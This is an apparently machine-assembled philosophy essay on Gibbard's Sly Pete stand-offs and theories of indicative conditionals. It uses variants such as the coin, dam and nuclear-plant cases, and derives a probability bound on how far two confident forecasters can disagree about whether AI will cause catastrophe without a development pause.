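# Gibbard's Sly Pete Stand-offs and Disagreement over Conditional Forecasts of AI Catastrophe

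## The riverboat case and the ideas needed to discuss it

A conditional is a sentence built around "if", such as "if the train is on time, we'll be home by ten". The clause after "if" is the antecedent, the other clause is the consequent, and logicians write the general form as "if A, C". People rarely misunderstand conditionals, but philosophers and linguists still disagree about what "if" means, partly because of cases called stand-offs, or Sly Pete cases. In a stand-off, one speaker properly asserts "if A, C" and another properly asserts "if A, not C", and neither relies on a false belief. Both seem to be right, yet they seem to contradict each other. Disputes about the future of artificial intelligence are often worded this way, with one person predicting a catastrophe if development goes on and another predicting none. So it matters whether two people who talk this way must disagree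 about some fact.

### Sly Pete

The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the original case in 1981, in a paper on two theories of conditionals, and Schwarz quotes the passage in *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*. Sly Pete and Mr. Stone are playing poker on a Mississippi riverboat. Pete must now either call, which means matching Stone's bet so that the better hand takes the money, or fold, which means giving up. The narrator has two henchmen in the room. Zack sees Stone's hand, which is quite good, and signals its content to Pete. Jack sees both hands and knows that Pete's is the losing one. Then everyone has to leave the room. A few minutes later each henchman slips the narrator an unsigned note, one with the words "If Pete called, he won" and the other with "If Pete called, he lost". The narrator cannot tell who wrote which, but he trusts both men and concludes that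 Pete folded.

Jack reasons that Pete had the worse hand, so if Pete called, he lost. Zack has not seen Pete's cards, but he knows that Pete knows both hands. He also relies on Pete being bent on winning, which *Jackson Classifying Conditionals* makes explicit in its retelling of the story. Such a player calls only when he holds the better hand, so Zack concludes that if Pete called, he won. In the same retelling, the informant in Jack's position doesn't know about the cheating, so it does not occur to him that Pete would see the loss coming.

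*Conditional belief* (2025), a handout for a metaphysics course, lists three ways the game could have ended. Each henchman can rule out one, and the person who reads both henchmen's notes can rule out two.

| Outcome | Zack | Jack | Reader of both notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete called and won | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Pete called and lost | ruled out | open | ruled out |
| Pete folded | open | open | open |

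One note rules out that Pete called and won, and the other rules out that he called and lost, so the reader can conclude that he folded without knowing who wrote which note.

This is odd because the two notes look like a flat disagreement. Nobody who thought that Pete might have called could sensibly have written both. Yet the henchmen's views of the game are compatible, because both leave open the bottom row, which is what happened. Neither man made a mistake in reaching his view. Swanson's *Subjunctive Biscuit and Stand-Off Conditionals* quotes Gibbard's verdict that neither speaker "has any relevant false beliefs", and that both may well suspect the whole relevant truth.

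The story depends on Pete having folded. If he had called, he would have won or lost, and one of the henchmen would have ruled out what happened. That henchman would have been wrong, either Zack about Pete's knowledge or motives, or Jack about the cards. Two speakers who have ruled out opposite outcomes outright can both be free of error only if the antecedent is false.

### The same case with a coin

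*Conditional belief* points out that someone who learned all the circumstances of the poker game, including Pete's losing hand, should affirm only "If Pete called, he lost". Jack may therefore simply know better than Zack, whose note might be a reasonable guess from incomplete evidence. A fair test needs informants with equally good evidence.

*Conditionals and Propositions in Semantics* (Rothschild 2013) describes a stand-off about a coin. Alfred, Bob and Catherine know that someone may or may not flip the coin at noon. Alfred knows that he will be told within a minute if it lands heads, and Bob knows that he will be told within a minute if it lands tails. Catherine will be told nothing about the coin, but the two men may pass her notes. At 12:01 neither man has heard anything. Alfred infers that the coin did not land heads, so he writes, "If it was flipped, it landed tails." Bob infers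 that it did not land tails, so he writes, "If it was flipped, it didn't land tails." Catherine concludes from the two notes that nobody flipped it.

The inference is easy to get backwards. Goldstein (2022), in *Sly Pete in dynamic semantics*, opens with the same coin but adds "heads", in brackets, to both notes, which seems to swap them. Alfred would have heard if the coin had landed heads, and he did not, so he can rule out heads. Yet in Goldstein's version he writes that if the coin was flipped, it landed heads. Rothschild's own wording is correct. The slip does not affect Goldstein's later argument, which needs only two people with compatible information who accept opposite conditionals, and the case has two such people whichever man writes which note.

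Getting no message is good evidence for Alfred only because the messages are reliable. If the messenger sometimes forgot, Alfred could be confident of tails but not certain.

Another version, which Priest takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals*, involves no promises or motives. Water in a lake behind a dam can leave through Top Gate, and then runs east through East Gate or west through West Gate. If the east lever is down, opening Top Gate also opens East Gate, and if the west lever is down, it also opens West Gate. If both levers are down, Top Gate will not open, because the machinery cannot move three gates at once. Esther knows that the east lever is down, and thinks that if Top Gate is open, all the water will run east. Wesla knows that the west lever is down, and thinks that if Top Gate is open, all the water will run west. Southie knows how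 the machinery works but not which levers are down. Southie hears from both of them, knows they are reliable, and infers that Top Gate is closed.

An engineer who inspects both levers learns that Top Gate is closed, but learns nothing that would favour Esther over Wesla. The same goes for a person who watched the coin from 11:59 onwards and saw that nobody touched it. Fuller knowledge favours one of the two conditionals in the poker game but not here, so the puzzle cannot depend on one informant's having inferior evidence.

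### Indicative and subjunctive conditionals

The sentences in the notes are indicative conditionals, "if" sentences about what is or will be so. A subjunctive conditional has "would" in it, as in "if Pete had called, he would have lost". A person can accept one kind and reject the other even when both are about the same subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the standard example, about President Kennedy's assassination. One can accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", since somebody certainly killed him, and still reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Writers usually credit the pair to the philosopher Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences in 1970 were a little different: he thought "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy,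 Kennedy would be alive today" was justified, but not "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today".

If the riverboat notes are put into the subjunctive, only one of them is true. Stone held the winning cards, so if Pete had called, he would have lost. Zack would agree once he had seen both hands. He need not conclude that his note was a mistake, because it was about what Pete did, given what Zack then knew about him. In the coin case, by contrast, Alfred has no reason to think that the coin would have landed tails if someone had flipped it. His evidence is that no news of heads arrived, and a flip could have produced such news.

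Stand-offs can occur with "would" conditionals as well as indicatives, as an example from Swanson shows. Some parents may take a trip to London, and if they go they will bring exactly one of their three daughters, Dawn, Eve and Fran. Their sons Al and Bert each overhear part of a conversation in which the parents tell one girl that she is the one. Al can tell only that the girl is not Fran, and Bert can tell only that she is not Eve. Daydreaming about the trip, Al says that if Dawn weren't with them, Eve would be. Bert says that if Dawn weren't with them, Fran would be. The pattern of elimination is the same as in the poker table, with "they chose Dawn" in place of "Pete folded". Swanson's example is rather special, since it depends on how people talk about wishes, but it shows that changing the grammar doesn't guarantee a way out of a stand-off.

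Sentences about the future are harder to classify. Before Pete has acted, one henchman would say "If Pete calls, he will win" and the other "If Pete calls, he will lose". Philosophers have traditionally classed these as indicatives. Some theorists, including Gibbard, have grouped them with the "would" sentences instead, with some reason. Someone who says "if you go in you will get hurt" will say, after the roof has fallen in on an empty room, "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the traditional classification but acknowledges that this easy shift from "will" to "would" needs explaining. Forecasts are nearly always "will" sentences, so their classification is uncertain too.

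### Supposition and degrees of confidence

A proposition is what somebody says with a plain sentence such as "Pete folded", and it is true or false depending on how the world is. Rothschild describes the usual technical version, on which a sentence in a context determines, for each possible state of the world, whether the sentence is true there. Philosophers disagree about whether "if Pete called, he won" expresses a proposition in this sense, and Gibbard used his riverboat case to argue that it does not. We can discuss when people accept a conditional without first settling this dispute.

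In what philosophers now call the Ramsey test, a person judges "if A, C" by supposing A, keeping as many of their other beliefs as they can, and seeing what they then think about C. The test goes back to a footnote in *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Ramsey imagined two people arguing about "If p, will q?" when both are in doubt about p. He wrote that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then disputing whether q holds.

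The test produces both henchmen's notes. Zack supposes that Pete called, keeps his belief that Pete knew both hands and wanted to win, and concludes that Pete held the better cards and won. Jack also supposes that Pete called, but he keeps his belief that Pete held the worse cards and concludes that Pete lost. Each applies the test correctly to what he knows. Ramsey remarked in the same footnote that "if p, q" and "if p, not q" are in a sense contradictories. That suits two people who argue from the same knowledge, but Zack and Jack know different things, and neither has heard the other's evidence.

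Ramsey also described the two people as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, and this makes the test numerical. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A conditional credence is one's confidence in C on the supposition that A, and it is a ratio:

P(C given A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not 0.

Here P stands for a person's credences. An onlooker at the card table might have credence 0.5 that Pete folded, 0.4 that he called and won, and 0.1 that he called and lost. (The proportions come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) To judge "if Pete called, he won", the onlooker considers only the cases in which Pete called. These have a total credence of 0.5, of which 0.4 is for winning, so the conditional credence is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The large chance of a fold does not count for or against the conditional.

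According to Adams's thesis, a conditional is acceptable to the degree of one's conditional credence in its consequent given its antecedent. So the onlooker should find "if Pete called, he won" acceptable to degree 0.8, and "if Pete called, he lost" acceptable to degree 0.2. Rothschild finds the thesis easy to confirm by considering examples, and notes that researchers have tested it on people's judgements.

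Suppose Zack and Jack also give 0.5 credence to Pete's having folded. Zack gives the rest of his credence to a win and Jack gives the rest of his to a loss, so their conditional credences that Pete won, given that he called, are 1 and 0 respectively. They agree on how likely Pete was to call but disagree as much as possible about whether he won if he did. On Adams's thesis, each man's note is fully acceptable to him, but the thesis doesn't settle whether either note is true.

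Once the narrator is certain that Pete folded, P(A) is 0, so the ratio in the formula is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a fact about how people use indicatives: someone who is sure that Ann is in Paris has no use for thoughts that begin "If Ann is not in Paris". The narrator needed both notes to find out what Pete did, but he no longer has any use for them now that he knows.

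### The matching dispute about AI

Suppose two people are forecasting the effects of AI, and both use "pause" to mean a halt to the development of more capable AI. One says, "If there is no pause, AI will cause a catastrophe." The other says, "If there is no pause, AI will not cause a catastrophe."

The forecasters' conditionals have the same antecedent and opposite consequents, like the two notes. But two people can produce such a pair when one of them has simply made a mistake. The riverboat case was a stand-off because Zack and Jack had each ruled out a different outcome, on good grounds and without any false belief. The forecasters' wording cannot show whether their evidence has the same structure, so that has to be shown separately.

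## Does a stand-off show that conditionals are neither true nor false?

Gibbard drew a large conclusion from the riverboat. He thought that indicative conditionals do not express propositions, which would mean that neither henchman's note is true or false. Someone who agrees with him can still call the notes sensible and useful. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Zack and Jack both write sincerely, and neither has a false belief about anything relevant.
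2. A sincere speaker says something false only if he is mistaken about something relevant.
3. So if the notes express propositions, both propositions are true.
4. By Conditional Non-Contradiction, "if A, C" and "if A, not C" are incompatible whenever A is possible. Pete could have called, so the notes cannot both be true if "if" works the same way in each.
5. So either the notes express no propositions, or the proposition a conditional expresses depends on the speaker's information.
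6. The proposition does not depend on the speaker's information.
7. So the notes express no propositions.

Other sentences show the kind of dependence that Gibbard rejects in step 6. If Zack writes "I am hungry", he says that Zack is hungry, and if Jack writes it, he says that Jack is. Perhaps each man's conditional is likewise about what his own information leaves open. If so, the two notes do not conflict. Gibbard considered this explanation and, as Swanson reports, objected to the "radical dependence" of what people say on what they believe.

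The unsigned notes show why Gibbard was unwilling to accept that the content of a conditional depends on the speaker's information. Someone who finds an unsigned note reading "I am hungry" realizes that he doesn't know who is hungry. The narrator on the riverboat does not seem to be missing anything like that. He cannot tell whose information lies behind which note, yet he understands and believes both, and works out that Pete folded. Speakers normally expect their hearers to be able to tell what they are saying. If the dependence were real, neither henchman would have made clear what he was saying, and nobody would have noticed.

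Some philosophers accept the dependence anyway. Robert Stalnaker, whose theory was Gibbard's main target, later adopted a version of this view. Priest holds that Esther and Wesla, the two observers at the dam, both speak truly because their contexts differ. Other critics reject an earlier step. Some say that one of the notes is false, and others say that both are true.

### Was Zack wrong?

The first two steps don't quite rule out that either henchman said something false. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and says that it will lose. If it wins, she has said something false, even though everything she relied on was true. So step 2 holds only if the relevant beliefs include the one the speaker expresses. Zack's relevant beliefs then include the belief that if Pete called, he won. Gibbard cannot assume in step 1 that this belief isn't false, because that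 is what he is trying to show.

His argument works better as a challenge to say what Zack was wrong about. The lottery player was wrong about the draw, but Zack correctly believed that Stone's hand was quite good, that Pete knew both hands, and that Pete would not deliberately make a losing call. Zack had no view on whether Pete's hand was better.

Weirich (2020), in *Defending Truth Values for Indicative Conditionals*, argues that Zack was wrong. On her view, "If Pete called, he won" is true only if Pete held the winning hand, and he didn't. She thinks Zack wrongly inferred the conditional from something he knew about Pete's character, that Pete would have called only if calling would lead to a win. Perhaps Pete would never have called with those cards, but on her view it is still true that if he did call, he lost.

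Jack's better view of the table makes this attractive. Someone who knew everything about the game would side with Jack, but would also know that Pete folded and so would more naturally say that Pete *would have* lost. Gibbard and Weirich disagree about what would happen if the henchmen compared notes. Gibbard predicts that neither would think he had been wrong, since each would see that his note was well founded when he wrote it. Weirich predicts that Zack would stop believing his conditional. Both could be right, because a person can stop using a sentence without deciding that it was false when he wrote it.

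Weirich's account of Zack's error is harder to accept. Zack only needs to know that Pete didn't call and lose. He doesn't need any premise about what Pete would have done. Dorothy Edgington's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a simple example of the same inference. A bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know about their colours is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if x isn't red, y is.

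Suppose that x is red and y is green, and that a friend has seen y but not x. Your friend says that if x isn't red, neither ball is. You say that if x isn't red, y is. This case has the same structure as the riverboat case, with the colour of y in place of the cards, and your friend has Jack's advantage. If Zack was wrong, you were wrong too, and you reached your conditional by an inference that hardly anyone would question. Weirich can accept that result, but she would then have to say that a very common way of arriving at conditionals can lead from a truth to a falsehood, not that Zack made a slip.

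### The two gates

Bennett's case of the dam takes away Jack's advantage altogether. The positions of the two levers settle what Top Gate can do:

| East lever | West lever | If someone tries to open Top Gate |
|---|---|---|
| down | up | it opens, and the water runs east |
| up | down | it opens, and the water runs west |
| down | down | it cannot open |

Esther, who knows only about the east lever, is left with the first and third rows. Top Gate can be open only in the first, so she expects the water to run east if the gate is open. Wesla, who knows only about the west lever, is left with the second and third rows and expects the water to run west if the gate is open. In fact both levers are down. Each observer knows the position of one lever and how the machinery works, and neither's evidence undermines what the other has seen. Any reason to call Esther wrong is equally a reason to call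 Wesla wrong.

Bennett's case therefore rules out, as he intended, the reply that the better-informed speaker was right and the other wrong. But a critic can still say that both were wrong. Weirich gives this answer to another symmetrical case, from David Barnett. Barnett is certain that he is conscious, so he is certain that if there is only one conscious being, it is David Barnett. Everyone else should be just as certain that if there is only one conscious being, it is not David Barnett. Weirich finds this case more persuasive than Gibbard's, but she replies that nothing in the world settles who the lone conscious being is, on the supposition that there is only one, so both conditionals are false. She therefore has to give up the principle that one of "if A, C" and "if A, not C" must be true.

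If we apply that answer to the dam, Esther and Wesla both said something false. Southie trusted them both and correctly inferred that Top Gate was closed. Southie would then have learned a truth from two falsehoods. This can happen, but here it was no accident, because reports like theirs, from people who know what Esther and Wesla know, will always lead a listener to the right conclusion about Top Gate. It would be odd if such reliable reports were false every time.

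It is also not obvious that Weirich's own theory implies that both conditionals are false. Weirich (2015), in *Truth and Consequence*, proposes that "if A, C" is true when some relation makes C a consequence of A. Mechanical links connect the east lever to East Gate and the west lever to West Gate. Both conditionals are true if those links count, but neither is true if the links don't count because the machinery is jammed.

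### Could both notes be true?

Another way to resist Gibbard is to accept that both notes are true and reject Conditional Non-Contradiction. The material conditional, the oldest theory of "if" in modern logic, has this result. On this theory, "if A, C" is false only when A is true and C is false. In both notes, A is the claim that Pete called. He folded, so both notes are true.

This reading also explains what the narrator did. Zack's note amounts to "either Pete folded or he won", and Jack's to "either Pete folded or he lost". Pete cannot have both won and lost, so he folded. The narrator doesn't need to know who wrote which note, because each sentence expresses the same proposition whoever writes it. The problem that made Gibbard reject dependence on the speaker does not arise. (In the same paper Gibbard gave a separate proof that, on a plausible assumption about conditionals inside conditionals,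 any truth conditions for "if" collapse into these.)

If the notes don't contradict each other, we need to explain why they seem to. Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, offers an explanation that distinguishes when a statement is proper to say from when it is true. "She is poor but honest" is true if she is poor and honest, and "but" adds only a signal of contrast. Jackson thinks that "if" also adds a signal. On his view, someone who says "if A, C" claims that the material conditional is true and signals that this claim is robust with respect to A, meaning that it would stay probable if the speaker learned A.

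Jackson's racing example shows why robustness matters. A man reads in the paper that Hyperion won the 4.15, and when a friend asks who won, he answers, "Either Hyperion or Hydrogen." That is true, but it's the wrong thing to say, because if he found out that Hyperion had lost, he would drop the statement rather than conclude that Hydrogen had won. If the print had been blurred so that he could make out only the H, and no other horse's name began with H, the same answer would be fine, even if he thought Hydrogen had almost no chance. His friend could still rely on it after learning that one of the two horses had lost.

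When A is true, the material conditional "either not A, or C" is true exactly when C is. So the probability of the material conditional given A is P(C given A), which is never higher than the material conditional's unconditional probability. Both of Jackson's requirements are therefore met to the extent that P(C given A) is high, and this lets him derive Adams's thesis as a result about assertion.

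It also gives him a replacement for Conditional Non-Contradiction. On one body of evidence, P(C given A) and P(not C given A) add up to 1, so they cannot both be high, and nobody can properly assert both conditionals, though two people with different evidence can each assert one. Jackson gave his own example two years before Gibbard's paper appeared. Harry says that if Fred went to the rock concert, he must have gone by car, because there was a transport strike. George says that if Fred went, it wasn't by car, because Fred refuses on principle to travel by car. They conclude that Fred stayed away, and neither accuses the other of error.

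Edgington points out a weakness in Jackson's comparison. People who think that the Republicans will lose an election may well reject the sentence "If the Republicans win, they will double income tax". They think it is unlikely, whereas they might regard "Even Gödel understood logic" as probably true but badly put. Jackson later seemed to accept that ordinary speakers are mistaken about such conditionals, which is a lot to concede in order to keep the truth-table account.

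### Williamson's defence

Timothy Williamson offered a different defence of the material reading in his book *Suppose and Tell* (2020). *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account* (van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven, 2023) sets out this defence in detail and argues against it. Williamson agrees that people judge a conditional by supposing the antecedent and asking about the consequent. But he thinks this is only a heuristic, a quick method that usually works, and does not give the meaning of "if". People also use a second method, accepting a conditional because someone they trust has told them it. The two methods can clash, and Williamson designed a stand-off in which they do.

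Several warning lights at a nuclear plant depend on one detector beside the core. If the detector is working, every light is red when the core is overheating and green when it is not. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. An engineer called East sees one red light and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." An engineer called West sees a different light, which is green, and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." The controller trusts them both but doesn't know what either saw. She accepts both reports and correctly concludes that the detector is not working.

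She could not have accepted both reports by supposing that the detector works, since she would then have concluded that the core both was and was not overheating. Williamson argues that she instead took the reports on trust, and that what she accepted must therefore be two claims that can be true together. By ordinary standards each engineer knows what he reports, and nobody can know a falsehood. If the reports are material conditionals, both are true and her conclusion follows from them in one step.

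As in Bennett's case, the two sides have equally good evidence, since each engineer saw one light. But Edgington has a reply that does not require the material reading. Anyone who is certain of C on the supposition of A must also be certain that "A and not C" is false. East is therefore committed to "either the detector is broken or the core is overheating", whatever "if" means, and West to the corresponding claim. The controller can combine these commitments. Her reasoning shows that anyone who is certain of a conditional is committed to the corresponding material conditional, which is compatible with the original conditional meaning something more.

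Van Rooij and colleagues describe other ways to explain the inference. In one, "if A, C" has the same truth value as C when A is true, and has no truth value when A is false. If Pete called, one of the two notes is false whether he won or lost, so a reader who trusts both can infer that he folded. Because he folded, neither note is true or false. This agrees with Gibbard about these two notes but not with his general conclusion, since on this theory Zack's note would have been true if Pete had called and won.

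### Unlikely antecedents

The material reading looks most plausible when the speakers are certain. If Zack has completely ruled out that Pete called and lost, his credence in the material conditional is 1, and so is his conditional credence that Pete won, given that he called. When speakers are less than certain, the two credences differ, and the difference can be very large.

In Edgington's example, someone is 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a job, and thinks it only 10% likely that she will decline if she is offered it. That leaves a 1% chance that Sue gets the offer and declines, and a 9% chance that she gets it and accepts. Most people would say that "If Sue is offered the job, she will decline" is 10% likely. Read as a material conditional, it is true whenever there is no offer, so its probability is

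P(not A) + P(A) × P(C given A) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

The opposite conditional, that she will accept if she gets the offer, has a probability of 99% on the same reading. The person would have to be highly confident of both.

Conditional forecasts often have unlikely antecedents. If they are material conditionals, someone who is 90% sure that AI development will pause must be at least 90% confident that if there is no pause, AI will cause a catastrophe, and just as confident that if there is no pause, it won't. Hardly anyone who asked for a forecast would want those numbers. The material conditional also gives strange results when confidence changes. In another of Edgington's examples, travellers think it 20% likely that a road will be impassable if it snows. When the chance of snow falls from 50% to 25%, the probability of the material conditional rises from 60% to 80%, although the travellers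 have learned nothing new about the road.

Denials are a worse problem for the view that these conditionals are material conditionals. Denying a material conditional means saying that its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Someone who denied that AI will cause a catastrophe if there is no pause would therefore be predicting that there will be no pause. But people can reject that conditional without taking any view on whether there will be a pause.

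Williamson knows that the two measures diverge, but he points out that the suppositional method never gives a higher probability than the material reading, and concludes that it errs on the side of caution. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that a reliable shortcut should not produce errors this large and regular. Very few people die of heat exposure, so on the material reading it is almost certain that if Alice gets lost in Death Valley in July, she won't die of heat exposure. Telling Alice this would put her in danger. People must rely on the suppositional method to avoid acting on this supposedly correct answer, so it is strange to call the method a heuristic for finding it.

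They also make the point with bets. Experiments suggest that people treat their conditional credence as the fair price of a bet on a conditional. With Edgington's figures, such a person would accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if "If Sue is offered the job, she will decline" is true. If the ticket pays whenever the conditional is true on the material reading, it also pays when Sue gets no offer, so it is worth 91 cents and the seller should expect to lose 81. People would more naturally call the bet off if Sue gets no offer. That spares the seller the loss, but it is hard to reconcile with the material reading, on which the buyer has won.

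The evidence about testimony is more mixed. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people heard an expert or a novice assert a conditional, such as that patients on a ward will make a good recovery if they have malaria. Hearers became more confident of the consequent given the antecedent, especially when the speaker was an expert. If they had accepted only a material conditional, they should also have become less confident that a patient had malaria, or more confident of a good recovery. But neither estimate changed when both started near the middle of the scale, and both rose when they started very low. This counts against the idea that a trusted speaker passes on only a material conditional.

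Other experiments by the same group found that people trust an expert less after the expert says something surprising. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest that a real controller, faced with two reports that seem to conflict, might therefore doubt her engineers before she doubted her detector. As far as they know, no one has tested how people respond to a conflicting pair of conditionals. Southie and the riverboat narrator both know that their informants are reliable, so the finding doesn't affect the logic of a stand-off. But it suggests that people outside the stories may respond to one less calmly.

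### Are any conditionals true?

Gibbard draws a conclusion about indicative conditionals in general from one unusual pair. To do so, he has to assume that "if" works the same way in all of them. The assumption is reasonable, since nothing in the grammar of the notes sets them apart from other indicative conditionals. But it also means that a single clear case of a true indicative conditional would count against his conclusion.

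Weirich thinks many conditionals are true. Suppose a jar of nuts holds only almonds. It follows that if someone takes a nut out, it will be an almond. Whatever follows from a truth is true, so that conditional is true. She calls this the Entailment Argument. She prefers it to the more common observation that people assert and deny conditionals as if they had truth values, because that observation is only evidence of how people talk.

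A defender of Gibbard will question the word "follows". Adams, who also doubted that conditionals have truth values, defined a valid argument as one in which the improbability of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. Someone who is nearly certain about the almonds, before hearing anything else about the jar or the selection, will usually be nearly certain of the conditional, and we can say this without calling the conditional true. Weirich knows that Adams revised the notion of entailment, and thinks the arguments that led him to do so fail. So her argument can't settle the matter alone, but it does show how much people must give up to accept Gibbard's conclusion.

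She has another complaint, which I find more telling for conditionals about nature. If someone lets go of a helium balloon, it will rise, and this is so because of helium, not anybody's opinions. Edgington herself raised a similar worry about people who believe in rain dances. Given their beliefs, it is reasonable for them to accept that if they perform the dance, it will rain. An outsider wants to say that they are wrong, and calling the conditional reasonable given their beliefs doesn't express that. Gibbard's side can answer that the outsider should instead criticise the dancers' false beliefs about what causes rain. In a stand-off neither side has a false belief to criticise, which is why the absence of one mattered so much.

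The argument may also apply to more conditionals than Gibbard wanted, since he held that conditionals with "would" do express propositions. Swanson's two brothers, who disagree about which sister would be on the London trip, have no relevant false beliefs either, so the same reasoning would imply that at least some "would" conditionals do not express propositions. Swanson expects Gibbard and Bennett to be reluctant to accept this. Forecasts are hard to class with either the riverboat notes or the "would" conditionals, but Gibbard grouped "will" conditionals with the "would" ones. So even if his argument about the riverboat notes is sound, it does not follow on his view that "If there is no pause, AI will cause a catastrophe" lacks a truth value.

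Gibbard's conclusion therefore depends on four premises that other philosophers have rejected:

| Premise | Who rejects it | What they say instead |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere speaker who relies on no false belief says nothing false | Weirich | Zack's note was false, and in some symmetrical cases both conditionals are false |
| "If A, C" and "if A, not C" cannot both be true when A is possible | Jackson; Williamson | Both are true whenever A is false |
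| What a conditional expresses does not depend on the speaker's information | Stalnaker; Priest | The two speakers express different propositions, and both can be true |
| What holds of the two notes holds of indicative conditionals generally | van Rooij and colleagues, in the three-valued theory they describe | A conditional lacks a truth value only when its antecedent is false |

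## What happens when the informants are confident but not certain

Zack, Jack and the two observers at the dam had each ruled out an outcome completely, which forecasters hardly ever do. One forecaster might be 95% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe if there is no pause, while another is 95% confident that it won't. Both can hold these conditional credences without having reasoned badly, but only if their evidence is related in a particular way.

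### Jackson's two coins

Schwarz reports that Frank Jackson, in conversation, noticed a second problem in Gibbard's story, about evidence. The information that Pete knows Stone's hand seems to strongly support "if Pete called, he won". The information that Stone has the better hand seems to support the denial of that conditional just as strongly. Yet neither piece of information seems strong evidence against the other. If "strongly supports" means "makes highly probable", these claims cannot all be true.

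Schwarz avoids questions about how the two pieces of information bear on each other at a poker table by giving a version with two fair coins, tossed independently. The conditional is "If the first coin landed heads, the coins match." If you learn only that the coins match, the conditional seems certain. If you learn only that the second coin landed tails, the conditional seems certainly false, because the coins don't match if the first landed heads. But learning either fact leaves the other 50% likely.

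Schwarz leaves the proof as an exercise. Let X be the proposition that the conditional expresses, if it expresses one. Let E1 be the information that the coins match and E2 the information that the second coin landed tails. Assume only that E1 makes X more than 80% likely and E2 makes X less than 20% likely.

1. Given E1, not-X is less than 20% likely, so "not-X and E2" is also less than 20% likely.
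2. Given E1, E2 is 50% likely. So given both E1 and E2, not-X is less than 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, likely.
3. The same reasoning, starting from E2, shows that X is less than 40% likely given both.
4. But given both, the probabilities of X and not-X must add up to 100%, and here they add up to less than 80%.

So no single proposition can have the support that the conditional seems to have. E1 and E2 are both true only when both coins landed tails, which happens a quarter of the time. In that case, the first coin did not land heads, so the antecedent is false, as it was when Pete folded.

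Schwarz concludes that we cannot trust our intuitions about whether a piece of evidence supports a conditional. He thinks we also can't trust our judgements of how probable a conditional is, because these too are judgements about how far some evidence supports it. The evidence is the description of the situation if we are judging an imagined case, and our total evidence if we are judging the actual one.

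A forecaster can report a conditional credence instead of estimating the probability of X, so this need not be bad news for people who collect conditional forecasts. A conditional credence is a ratio of the probabilities of two ordinary propositions. In the coin example, the conditional credence that the coins match, given that the first landed heads, is 1 for someone who has learned E1 and 0 for someone who has learned E2. These figures are consistent because E1 and E2 cannot both be true if the first coin landed heads.

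### How far apart two people can be

Schwarz's post has only the 80% and 50% figures. The general rule below is not in it, but the same steps prove it. Write e1 for the probability that X is false given E1, and e2 for the probability that X is true given E2. These are the chances of error for someone who accepts X on the strength of E1 and for someone who rejects it on the strength of E2. Write a for P(E2 given E1) and b for P(E1 given E2), and assume that both are above 0. Given both pieces of evidence, the probability of not-X is at most e1/a and the probability of X is at most e2/b. Those probabilities add up to 1, so

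e1/a + e2/b ≥ 1.

With Schwarz's figures the left side is below 0.8, which is why they are inconsistent.

The same bound holds when we consider only the cases where A is true. If we replace X with an ordinary consequent C and add "given A" to every probability, e1 becomes the probability that C is false given A and E1, and a becomes the probability of E2 given A and E1. The definitions of e2 and b change in the same way. Conditional probabilities obey the usual rules of probability, so the same proof works. This version of the bound applies whatever "if" means, because A, C and the two pieces of evidence are all ordinary propositions.

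Suppose two forecasters start with a common prior, meaning the same credences before either receives their own evidence, and each then updates correctly. One becomes 95% confident of C given A, and the other 95% confident of not-C given A, so e1 and e2 are both 0.05. If a and b are equal, the bound becomes 0.1/a ≥ 1, so a is at most 0.1. This means that, given A and either forecaster's evidence, the other's evidence was at most 10% likely.

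| Each person's confidence, in opposite directions | Most likely that each one's evidence can have made the other's, given A |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |
| certain | 0% |

If a and b are unequal, one can be larger, but the other must then be smaller. For example, when both people are 95% confident and a is 50%, b can be at most about 5.6%.

The last row is the original stand-off. If Pete called, it could not be true both that he would never make a losing call and that he held the losing hand. The conflict is weaker in the other rows, but we can use them to check whether two confident people are in something like a stand-off. If each finds the other's evidence unsurprising even supposing A is true, they cannot both have reached 95% by updating correctly from a common prior.

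The bound does not restrict how well the two bodies of evidence fit together if A is false. If they fit together easily in that case, learning both is a reason to doubt A. But if the combination is just as surprising when A is false as when A is true, learning both does not change the probability of A.

### Messages that sometimes fail

Rothschild's coin case shows how this works when messages are not perfectly reliable. Alfred should get a message if the coin lands heads, and Bob should get one if it lands tails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone flips the coin at noon, and that 5% of the messages that should arrive don't. Nobody sends a false message. At 12:01 neither man has heard anything.

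| What happened | Probability beforehand | With Alfred hearing nothing | With Bob hearing nothing | With neither hearing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 25% | 1.25% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Tails | 25% | 25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Total | 100% | 76.25% | 76.25% | 52.5% |

Alfred considers only the flips consistent with his silence. These have a total probability of 26.25%, and tails accounts for 25 percentage points of that, so he is about 95% confident of tails given a flip. Bob is equally confident of heads. Each man on his own puts the chance of a flip at about 34%.

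Pooling the two men's evidence gives the last column. The chance of a flip falls to 2.5/52.5, or about 4.8%. Given a flip, heads and tails are equally likely. Catherine, who reads both notes, should therefore be confident of neither conditional, although each writer was 95% confident of his own.

The case meets the bound exactly. If there was a flip and Alfred heard nothing, there is only a 9.5% chance that Bob also heard nothing. If we know only that Alfred heard nothing, the chance is about 69%, because there may well have been no flip to report.

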